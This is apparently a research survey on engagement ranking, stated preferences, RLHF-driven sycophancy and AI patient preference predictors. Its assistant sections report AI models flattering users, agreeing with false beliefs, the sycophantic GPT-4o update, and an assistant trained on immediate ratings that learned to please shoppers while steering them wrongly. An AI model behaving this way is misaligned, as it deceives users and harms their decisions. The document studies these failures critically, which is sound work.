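If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising benefit. Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, the average value always lies between 2.9 and 3.1, and the best feed would keep Ruth watching for ten videos. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a bound which implies that the most engaging feed gives her at most about 2.2 less benefit than the best feed, which gives her roughly 20. An app that offers only language lessons might come close to these conditions, but a general feed, which mixes a friend's wedding photographs with quarrels between strangers, probably doesn't.

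A platform can't observe p, q or v directly, but it could ask a sample of users how satisfied they were after a session and compare their answers with the session's length. If span is greater than moreishness, satisfaction eventually rises with session length, because long sessions mostly mean that system 2 wanted more. If moreishness is greater, satisfaction eventually falls. A few thousand answers might therefore show whether the platform can rely on its billions of clicks.

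### What users say about the posts they get

Milli and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users a similar question in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from the accounts they followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

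Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, and they rated its political choices 0.18 lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline than the chronological one. So the algorithm increased the time people spent but hardly increased how much they said they wanted the posts overall, and decreased it for political posts.

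One would expect this result from moreish content, though the audit didn't measure moreishness. The audit also covered a single moment, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. The chronological timeline isn't a neutral baseline, because the algorithm influences which accounts people follow.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared users' feeds with their broader values. In autumn 2024 the researchers asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and used a language model to score the values expressed in posts. Users tended to follow accounts that expressed their own values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But when the algorithm selected from those accounts, the values it favoured had a correlation of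 −0.15 with the user's own. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

How well engagement reflects people's values seems to depend on the type of engagement. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to disagree. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X's algorithm may weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users argue with posts they dislike, and the algorithm then shows them more of those posts. They haven't tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people. If they are right, a platform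 could bring its feed closer to its users' values by changing the weights on data it already has.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a smaller study in which 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 each built an ideal news feed from 15 Facebook posts. The researchers compared each feed with one that ranked the same posts by how much engagement they had originally received. The participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement feed less than randomly generated feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The engagement feed did worse than a ranking unrelated to what participants wanted would have done, because it tended to put first the posts they put last or threw out.

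The study's design limits what this result shows. Kim and colleagues excluded four people whose clicks matched their stated preferences. Participants built feeds for one of three invented characters, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, rather than for themselves. The engagement feed reflected what was popular with Facebook users in general, whereas a real feed would have adapted to the individual. The result therefore shows that these young adults wouldn't choose the most popular posts for somebody else, but not that their own feeds are worse than random.

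### Feeds built on what people say they want

If engagement is a poor guide, a platform could ask people what they want and rank posts accordingly. Language models have made this much easier, because they can judge whether a post fits a written description.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) re-ranked people's X feeds by the same 19 values. In one experiment, 141 participants saw their usual feed beside one ranked by a value they held strongly, and correctly identified the re-ranked feed in 76% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. In another, 250 participants set the weights themselves with sliders and recognised the resulting feed 63% of the time. Among those who could adjust all 19 sliders, the order of posts in the new feed had almost no correlation (0.06) with the original order. So people can steer a feed by their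 values and usually notice the difference. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone was better off with the new feed.

People also leave a lot out when they describe what they want. One participant in a study by Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked for sports scores and injury reports and got a feed full of soccer. The participant mentioned American football, baseball, basketball and mixed martial arts only when an AI interviewer asked which leagues mattered. The study's 400 participants each began by describing a feed in their own words. Half then answered the interviewer's questions, and the other half wrote a second description with a list of things to consider. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their first description, and 23% had no preference. They approved of 56%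 of the posts in the interview feed and 50% of those in the first feed. The list made no significant difference for the other half.

The interview itself seems to have changed people. Participants who had been through it gave lower ratings even to posts based on their original description. Popowski and colleagues think this may be because the interview made them reflect on what they wanted. Some also found their new feed repetitive because they had specified it too narrowly. The study shows that a second statement can improve on a first, but it doesn't show that either is better than an ordinary feed, because none of the feeds it tested used engagement.

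The film recommender in *CTRL-Rec* (2025) combines the two kinds of data by starting from a user's past ratings and letting them adjust the results with written requests. Users of the film site Letterboxd found its recommendations more engaging and satisfying than those of a version without written requests, and reported no significant increase in effort. Films may be a favourable case because people usually choose one deliberately and then watch it for two hours.

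Short videos are a harder case because people scroll through them quickly. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a browser extension, prompts users to reflect while they scroll. For example, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension may propose avoiding video games as a preference. To bring in more of what the user has asked for, it finds suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab, so that YouTube's algorithm learns from this simulated behaviour as well as the user's own. It can also insert or remove videos directly.

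In a ten-day trial on YouTube Shorts, eight people used Compass and seven used a version with the same controls on a separate page.

| Average per participant | Compass | Separate controls |
|---|---|---|
| Share of videos matching a "see more" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on such videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Times they refined a preference | 11.5 | 0.14 |

Wanted videos took up a larger share of the Compass users' time than of their feeds, so they apparently held attention at least as well as other videos. One person in the other group forgot that the controls existed. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much unwanted content they saw or in whether they thought their time was well spent. With so few participants, the trial could have detected only a very large difference, and Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive. Both groups could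 state their preferences, so the trial compares two ways of collecting preferences and does not compare either with the feed that most people have.

### Whether stated preferences are any better

Economists have long distrusted stated preferences. Milli and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the published version of their audit that such preferences may not predict behaviour, and that participants may give the answers they think researchers want. People may also describe the person they would like to be. Someone who asks for documentaries and then skips them all may be weak-willed, or may never have wanted documentaries very much. The pantry owner's January resolution to give up crisps is similarly ambiguous.

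The studies can't rule this out. They show that what people engage with differs from what they say they want, but not which of these proxies is closer to their considered values. Answering yes or no to a tweet takes a second or two, and the answer may reflect a momentary preference, just as a click does. The same is true of users' ratings of chatbots. Kim and colleagues used invented characters to reduce the pressure on people to give respectable answers about themselves, but people may think others ought to read even more high-minded things than they would ask for themselves.

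Some evidence counts against the view that people merely say what sounds good. Milli and colleagues used participants' survey answers to simulate a timeline of the ten tweets each person most wanted. This timeline contained less anger and less overall hostility than the algorithm's. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and anyone trying to impress a researcher would presumably have rejected those too. The result also shows a risk for designers, because a feed that gives people what they ask for may show them less of what their opponents think.

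Stated preferences also seem to predict whether users keep returning to a platform. At a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in ranking can make users more likely to return. In the two-decision-maker model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so returning over months is better evidence of reflective benefit than staying for another video. But people also return out of habit, so it isn't conclusive. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media for a while were no less happy afterwards, and some were happier, which suggests that much ordinary use brings little benefit.

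A more direct test would give the same people an engagement feed and a stated-preference feed for several weeks each, show them how they had spent their time, and let them choose which to keep. Their choice would still be a proxy, but they would make it after seeing the results. None of these studies ran such a test. Until one does, a platform has good reason to treat clicks and survey answers as imperfect measures with different errors, and to be most cautious about posts where the two differ.

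## An assistant trained on approval

People rate an AI assistant's replies about as quickly as they click on posts or answer a survey about those posts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies, then use it to train the assistant. Some companies also train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their apps.

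People who ask for advice usually care about how things turn out, but they rate the advice before acting on it, so the rating reflects how well they expect things to go. The assistant's reply shapes that expectation. If Ruth asks which of three televisions to buy, an assistant can please her by identifying the right one or by making her confident about the wrong one. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards an assistant for making people unrealistically optimistic.

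Agreeing with people is often the easiest way to please them. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when the facts or sound judgement count against them.

### How a slight bias grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how sycophancy gets from people's comparisons of replies into the finished model. Suppose a man writes that he will ask his doctor for antibiotics to clear up his cold, which antibiotics can't do. Before any training on feedback, the model agrees with him in 20% of its replies and corrects him in the rest. People comparing an agreeing reply with a correction pick the agreeing one 60% of the time, perhaps because it sounds kinder.

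A standard reward model turns these picks into scores so that the difference between two replies' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that one is picked over the other. The agreeing reply therefore scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the correction. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correction can create this difference.

Training then looks for high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the optimisation pressure, the ideal result is

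new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × score).

In this example, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Share of replies that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

The people who compared the replies preferred agreement only 60% of the time, but the model ends up agreeing almost always.

Shapira and colleagues prove that optimisation makes agreement more common exactly when the average of e^(β × score), where β is the strength of optimisation, is higher for the original model's agreeing replies than for its corrections. Under very gentle optimisation, this amounts to checking whether the agreeing replies have the higher average score. The size of the change also depends on the original mix of agreement and correction, so there is little agreement to amplify in a model that almost never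 agreed with the false belief.

Average scores can mislead when optimisation is stronger. Suppose one agreeing reply in ten is so fawning that people prefer a correction 99 times out of 100, while the other nine still beat corrections 60% of the time. Agreeing replies now score slightly worse than corrections on average, so very gentle optimisation makes them rarer. But at β = 5 their share rises to 63%, because training removes the fawning ones and keeps the pleasant ones.

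The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is

λ = (1/β) × log(A/C),

where A and C are the averages of e^(β × score) for agreeing replies and corrections, or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the first example λ is 0.41, and agreement stays at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the original, this one is closest to what training would otherwise have produced.

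They have not trained a model this way, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The correction requires a program that can detect agreement, even when a reply only implies it, and a model optimised against that program may learn to agree in ways the program misses. The correction also requires knowing which beliefs are false. That is feasible for beliefs about antibiotics, but if Ruth believes she should leave her husband, nobody can decide whether to penalise agreement without first deciding what she would want on reflection.

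### Where the bias comes from

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each, and scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

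But human comparisons don't consistently favour agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large sets of them in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Annotators for Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values across five countries, preferred the less agreeable reply by 2.3. The bias seems to depend a good deal on whom a company asks and how.

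Some sycophancy also exists before a model is trained on any feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The versions trained only to predict text shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and they shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable person. However, they largely kept their answers when a user simply objected, whereas every version with later training gave way more often. Training on approval therefore can't explain all sycophancy, but it plausibly explains why a model abandons a correct answer that displeases someone.

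### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Because the update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

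Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal: users' ratings, their preferences between replies and how they used the product. If users' ratings had stopped reflecting the quality of the advice, collecting more ratings would not have revealed the problem. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it would add tests that do and give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

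### What people approve of when they ask for advice

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar problems in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. It defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for such harm.

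A small Claude model first screened out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales. One covers distorted beliefs, as when the assistant confirms a user's theory that relatives are spying on him. Another covers value judgements that users hand over to the assistant, such as whether a partner is "toxic". The last covers actions, as when somebody sends a break-up message that the assistant wrote. On a validation set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. Anthropic gives the approximate frequencies in its summary of the study:

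| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential on one of the scales, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users mostly asked the assistant to tell them whether they were in the wrong or what to write, and they usually accepted the answer with little resistance.

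To find out whether people liked these conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 other conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval fell well below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own, but it stayed above average where they had come to believe something false.

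Much of the difference comes from how the researchers identified these cases. A transcript can show that an action went against someone's values if the person later says so, for example by writing that the message "wasn't me". The same goes for value judgements. The people selected this way are largely those who already regret what they did, so their low ratings are unsurprising. Someone who has adopted a false belief can show it by acting on it, and if they never notice the mistake, they have no reason to be dissatisfied.

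The drop in approval therefore shows that some people reverse their judgement after acting on advice, but it doesn't show how many. The cases of distorted action exclude people who followed the assistant's advice and were pleased, or who regretted it without saying so.

Sharma and colleagues add several caveats. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and they probably do so most often when a conversation is unusually good or bad. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. The classifiers make mistakes, and the data come from a single assistant. High approval might also reflect a lasting wish to leave some decisions to others, in which case it would not be an error.

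Training also may not pass this approval on to the assistant. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit replies that take over a user's judgement, and sampled 32 replies to each. They then selected replies with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strictly barely changed how common the disempowering replies were, so the reward model apparently neither reproduced the users' bias nor corrected it.

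### Ratings given after the consequences

If ratings go wrong because people can't foresee the results of advice, a company could ask for the ratings later. But waiting for real results is slow, and letting people suffer the effects of bad advice is hard to justify. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the results. After each conversation, a language model predicts what the user would do and what would follow, and the rater sees this prediction before judging the assistant.

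This should remove the incentive to mislead, as long as the simulator doesn't rely on the assistant's claims. Suppose the assistant tells Ruth that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't. The lie helps the assistant's rating if she rates the conversation immediately, but not if a simulator with the true specifications first shows her unpacking a television without 8K. The simulator can make mistakes, but the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating unless its claims affect those mistakes.

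Liang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. In the shop, a customer needs one particular feature and can choose among three products. The assistant sees all the specifications, but the customer has to ask. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product without the feature is worth −1. The cheapest product with the feature is worth 1, and those that cost more are worth proportionally less. A language model played the customers and supplied the ratings used for training.

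A small assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to please the simulated customers almost perfectly, with a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its true value to them was −0.71, so they would have been better off leaving the shop. Training on ratings given after a simulated outcome lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true value to 0.18. True value was still 0.12 when the assistant's own, weaker model was the simulator.

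They then had 200 people each use one of two assistants, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Participants rated the assistant right after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature they needed. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
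|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared these assistants only by ratings at the end of the chat would have found practically no difference between them.

These were small models, and simple shopping tasks suit the method well. The only real-world evidence here is much weaker. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation with a chatbot, then asks again when something related happens, such as the arrival of a booking confirmation. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave 71 follow-up ratings. When they changed their rating of their trust in an answer, they mostly lowered it, often after checking other sources. The change was only just statistically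 significant (p = 0.045), and participants rated six qualities, so the result is more a reason to run a larger study than a finding to rely on.

### How close hindsight comes to reflection

Hindsight supplies facts about consequences, which are only part of what extrapolation requires. The researchers told the shoppers in the experiment which feature they needed, so the shoppers didn't have to work out what they valued. The study therefore shows that hindsight can correct false beliefs about a product, but not that it helps someone who is unsure whether she wants a television at all, and who might need to consider other arguments or know herself better.

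People also see the results only of the choice they make. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so someone who had wrongly given up on finding a suitable product would not have found out. The simulator could also show the results of the alternatives, although for a decision about a marriage it would have to predict two lives.

The length of the simulation also matters. Liang and colleagues prove that, with a long enough simulation, ratings come arbitrarily close to those of a person who has seen all the consequences. The possible error shrinks in proportion to γ^(N+1), where N is the number of steps shown and γ is how much the person values each step relative to the one before. For someone whose concern for the future falls by 1% a week, a year of simulated hindsight could still miss up to 59% of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. This limit hardly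 matters for a decision about buying a television, but it might for one about choosing a career.

A harder problem is that advice can change the person who later judges it. The Claude users who acted on false beliefs kept approving of the conversations that had encouraged those beliefs, and they would probably still have approved a month later. A simulated outcome could help by showing that the beliefs were false, but the simulation would have to be accurate on that point and the person would have to be willing to accept it. When advice changes someone's values, as in the earlier heroin and kiwi fruit examples, a later approving rating can't show whether the person has discovered something or been corrupted. Hindsight ratings are therefore much better evidence of considered preferences than immediate ratings when the goal is clear and the result is soon visible, but they are much weaker evidence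 when the advice affects what a person believes or wants.

### When a model does the rating

Companies can also replace human raters with a language model that grades replies against written rules. Shapira and colleagues suggest that such feedback could avoid inheriting people's bias towards agreement, but the rules can reintroduce that bias.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked a Claude model to write a grading rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. For each value, they then trained one copy of a small model on a rubric emphasising it and another on a rubric emphasising its opposite.

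After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise these values wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test replies on average, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts. Training with a neutral rubric gave a rate of 37.9%. The average gap between paired models grew from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to about 3 points after 1,000, and reached 6 points for supportiveness. In all 20 pairs, the model trained to emphasise the value wrongly agreed more often.

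The effect is modest, and it comes from one small model and values chosen to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the effects went in both directions. Still, the effect didn't require anyone to prefer flattery. The grading model rewarded agreement when it was given an admirable word to grade by, and training amplified that tendency.

Giving an assistant more information about its user can have a similar effect without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, 14 models wrongly agreed with the user 7 percentage points more often on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. In this study, knowing more about the user drew the replies closer to what she already believed, rather than to the advice she would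 want on reflection.

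## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would have chosen

An unconscious patient can't ignore advice they would dislike, as an assistant's user can, so somebody else has to decide for them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

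In many countries, S's family must choose as she would have chosen, not as they prefer or think best for her. In medical ethics, this is called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides the rule into the question of what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if she were able to, and the moral claim that this decision is the right one. Answering the question is a modest form of extrapolation, because it means supposing that S can decide again and applying her values to a situation she may never have considered.

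*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lacked the capacity to decide when important choices came up. Surrogates, the people who decide for them, should first follow any wishes the patient expressed, ideally in an advance directive (a document that sets out treatment wishes beforehand). If there are none, they should work out the patient's likely wishes from her values and past choices. They should rely on her best interests only if they know nothing about these. Most people never write an advance directive, and many directives are too vague to settle the decision, so surrogates often have to guess.

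### How often relatives guess correctly

Surrogates correctly predict what treatment a patient would want about 68% of the time, according to a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites this review in noting that even close relatives rarely do better. In the studies reviewed, people who could still decide for themselves said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates tried to predict their answers.

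Whether 68% accuracy is good for relatives depends on how much patients' wishes vary. Suppose 70 out of 100 patients would want a treatment and 30 would refuse it. Someone who always guesses "yes" will be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the patients, but will be wrong about all 30 who would refuse. Relatives who are right about 68% of each group will be slightly less accurate overall, but will recognise about 20 of the 30 refusals. A predictor can therefore be more accurate than relatives on average while being wrong about every patient with an unusual wish.

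### From population surveys to personal data

The ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the first detailed proposal for a patient preference predictor, or P3, in 2014. They wanted to survey a large sample of the population about their circumstances, attitudes, experiences and the treatment they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model would then find which characteristics are associated with which preferences. For S, it might estimate that most young women with a similar background would not want tube feeding to continue.

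According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler imagined three roles for this prediction. It could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives, settle the matter unless a relative objected, or settle the matter unless there was a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want doctors and relatives to use such a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would not.

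Critics objected that a decision about a patient should rest on her own reasons, not on averages, however accurate. Averages can also reflect things other than patients' values. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates* notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, which reflects historical mistrust as well as cultural differences. A model trained on such orders would predict that a Black patient is more likely than a white patient to want resuscitation. It couldn't distinguish a patient who values longer life from one whose community has learned to fear that doctors will give up too soon.

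Earp and colleagues responded with a personalised version, the P4. They would fine-tune a large language model, which means training it further, on a smaller set of texts by or about the patient. Doctors and relatives could then ask this "digital psychological twin" what she would want. It would also estimate how certain she would be and how she would want others to reach the decision, for example how much say to give her family. The proposal covers several kinds of training data, some much more directly relevant to medical choices than others.

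| Predictor | Training data |
|---|---|
| P3 | A population survey of personal characteristics and hypothetical treatment preferences |
| P4 from writing | The patient's emails, blog posts and social media, perhaps with records of past treatment decisions |
| P4 from questions | The patient's own answers about hypothetical treatments |
| P4 from trade-offs | The patient's choices in tasks designed to reveal what matters most to her |
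| P4 from other people | What relatives and friends say she would want |
| Combined P4 | Any of the personal data above, added to a model already trained on population data |

### What the experiments measured

Two of the P4's critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, helped build the first patient preference predictor based on machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports that their team used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information probably found in hospital records, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the remaining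 fifth. The best accuracy was 70.6%.

All three models, including the one that had only demographic data, did better than the participants' partners. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with the usual 68%, which comes from different people and questions. With 1,811 participants, the sampling error on the 70.6% is about two percentage points either way. But the study covers only one yes-or-no question, so the relevant baseline is a rule that always gives the more common answer. If 70% of the participants wanted CPR, that rule would have done almost as well as the best model.

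Other researchers have tried to predict people's choices from a few of their earlier ones. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 received some of the choices that 50 simulated patients had made between treatments with different features, and predicted the rest with an average accuracy of 70.5%. Accuracy was only 53% after five sample choices and 64% after ten, then levelled off with more. It was higher when the two treatments differed sharply. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, an earlier account of this work, compares the result with an accuracy of 50% for typical caregivers. That caregiver figure is far below the one in the 2006 review, so the comparison makes the model look better than it should.

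The researchers gave the simulated patients very similar preferences. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that it remains unclear whether language models can predict individual choices when people's preferences differ, which a personalised predictor must be able to do.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) concerns choices about which patient should receive a donated kidney, so it tests moral views rather than wishes about one's own treatment. Showing language models 20 of a respondent's choices made little or no systematic difference to how well they predicted that respondent's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices reached 82% accuracy, or 76% when the task allowed for indecision, so the choices contained enough information about the individual, but the language models did not use it.

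The highest figures come from prototypes of the P4. In August 2026, a study of P4-DT, a prototype trained on dilemmas, reported 81.7% accuracy with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project, which learns a person's priorities by taking them through scenarios, reported 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. That system also explains which values lead to each recommendation, which is useful to someone making a decision. However, agreement is a weaker result than prediction if people see the recommendation first, because some will be persuaded by it.

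Twelve patients are enough to show that a method deserves a larger trial, but too few to estimate its accuracy precisely. In one of GPT-4's tests, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.9 percentage points across simulated patients. If P4-DT's accuracy varied as much across real patients, its average over all similar patients could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 89%. Even 75% is above the surrogates' 68%, but a fair comparison would have surrogates predict choices in the same dilemmas, since some dilemmas are much easier to predict than others.

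A small trial can also miss the people a predictor serves worst. Suppose the predictor fails badly for one patient in ten, perhaps because these patients have converted to a strict religion or survived a previous illness. A trial of 12 people would then have a 28% chance of including none of them.

### Whether a personalised predictor adds anything

A P4 trained on a patient's emails learns to continue text as she would have written it, but doctors would use it to predict which treatment she would choose. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that being good at the first task makes a P4 good at the second only if the patient's texts reveal her views on the decision. If they don't, the P4 is unhelpful, and if they do, it is unnecessary because the doctors could read the texts themselves.

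Marchegiani illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed. Suppose that a month earlier she told a close friend in a long conversation that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. The P4 predicts that she wouldn't want life support. The prediction is right, but the conversation itself is better evidence because it also shows when she said this, to whom, and how seriously.

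If Alice had never written about illness, death or religion, the P4 would still produce an answer, but only from patterns its underlying model learned from other people. Her family would get a population average, as with the P3, but they would believe it came from Alice. If the P4 also imitated her way of writing, they would be even more likely to make this mistake.

Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this view. Recently she told a friend in confidence that she was having doubts, but she kept agreeing with her family because she feared their judgement. A model trained on all her statements will probably reproduce the view that appears most often. Earp and colleagues had suggested training longer on the more important sources,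 but here both views appear in recent private conversations, and anyone who knew which conversation to trust could read it instead of using a model.

Marchegiani proposes replacing the P4 with a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever. It would find relevant statements in the patient's records and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment. Relatives and doctors would then weigh them. Marchegiani concedes that this exposes more about the private lives of the patient and the people she wrote to than a single prediction would.

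The P4's proponents have not yet answered this argument directly. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) replied to earlier critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a month before Marchegiani's article appeared. They argue that a P4 could infer the structure of someone's preferences and apply it to circumstances nobody had discussed. It could draw on far more material than a relative can remember, and it would help patients who have no relatives. They add that a P4 need not be certain, because no surrogate is certain either.

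They also expect a P4 to give reasons that people can check. In their example, it cites an email John sent Jack in 1990 about Jack's father, who could no longer communicate after a stroke. John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. This example does little to support their case, because a search tool would find the same email without any risk of a language model inventing it.

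The better reply is that evidence often lies in a pattern that no single item reveals. You couldn't tell from any one of the 20 kidney choices what the respondent would choose for the next pair of patients, and a relative who read all 20 might not be able to tell either. The small neural network found the pattern from that one person's data. Marchegiani's dilemma is therefore weakest against a P4 trained on someone's answers and trade-offs, and strongest against one trained on emails and social media, where a few relevant remarks are scattered among thousands of irrelevant ones.

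Even a P4 trained on trade-offs will answer questions for which it has no evidence about the patient. Its makers could partly address this by asking the model each question with and without the patient's data. If the answer and its confidence stay the same, the family should know that the patient's data didn't change the prediction. The retriever still leaves the prediction to relatives, whose guesses are wrong about a third of the time. They might do better if they read the patient's own words, but that needs testing as much as the P4 does.

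### Why predictions are hard to check

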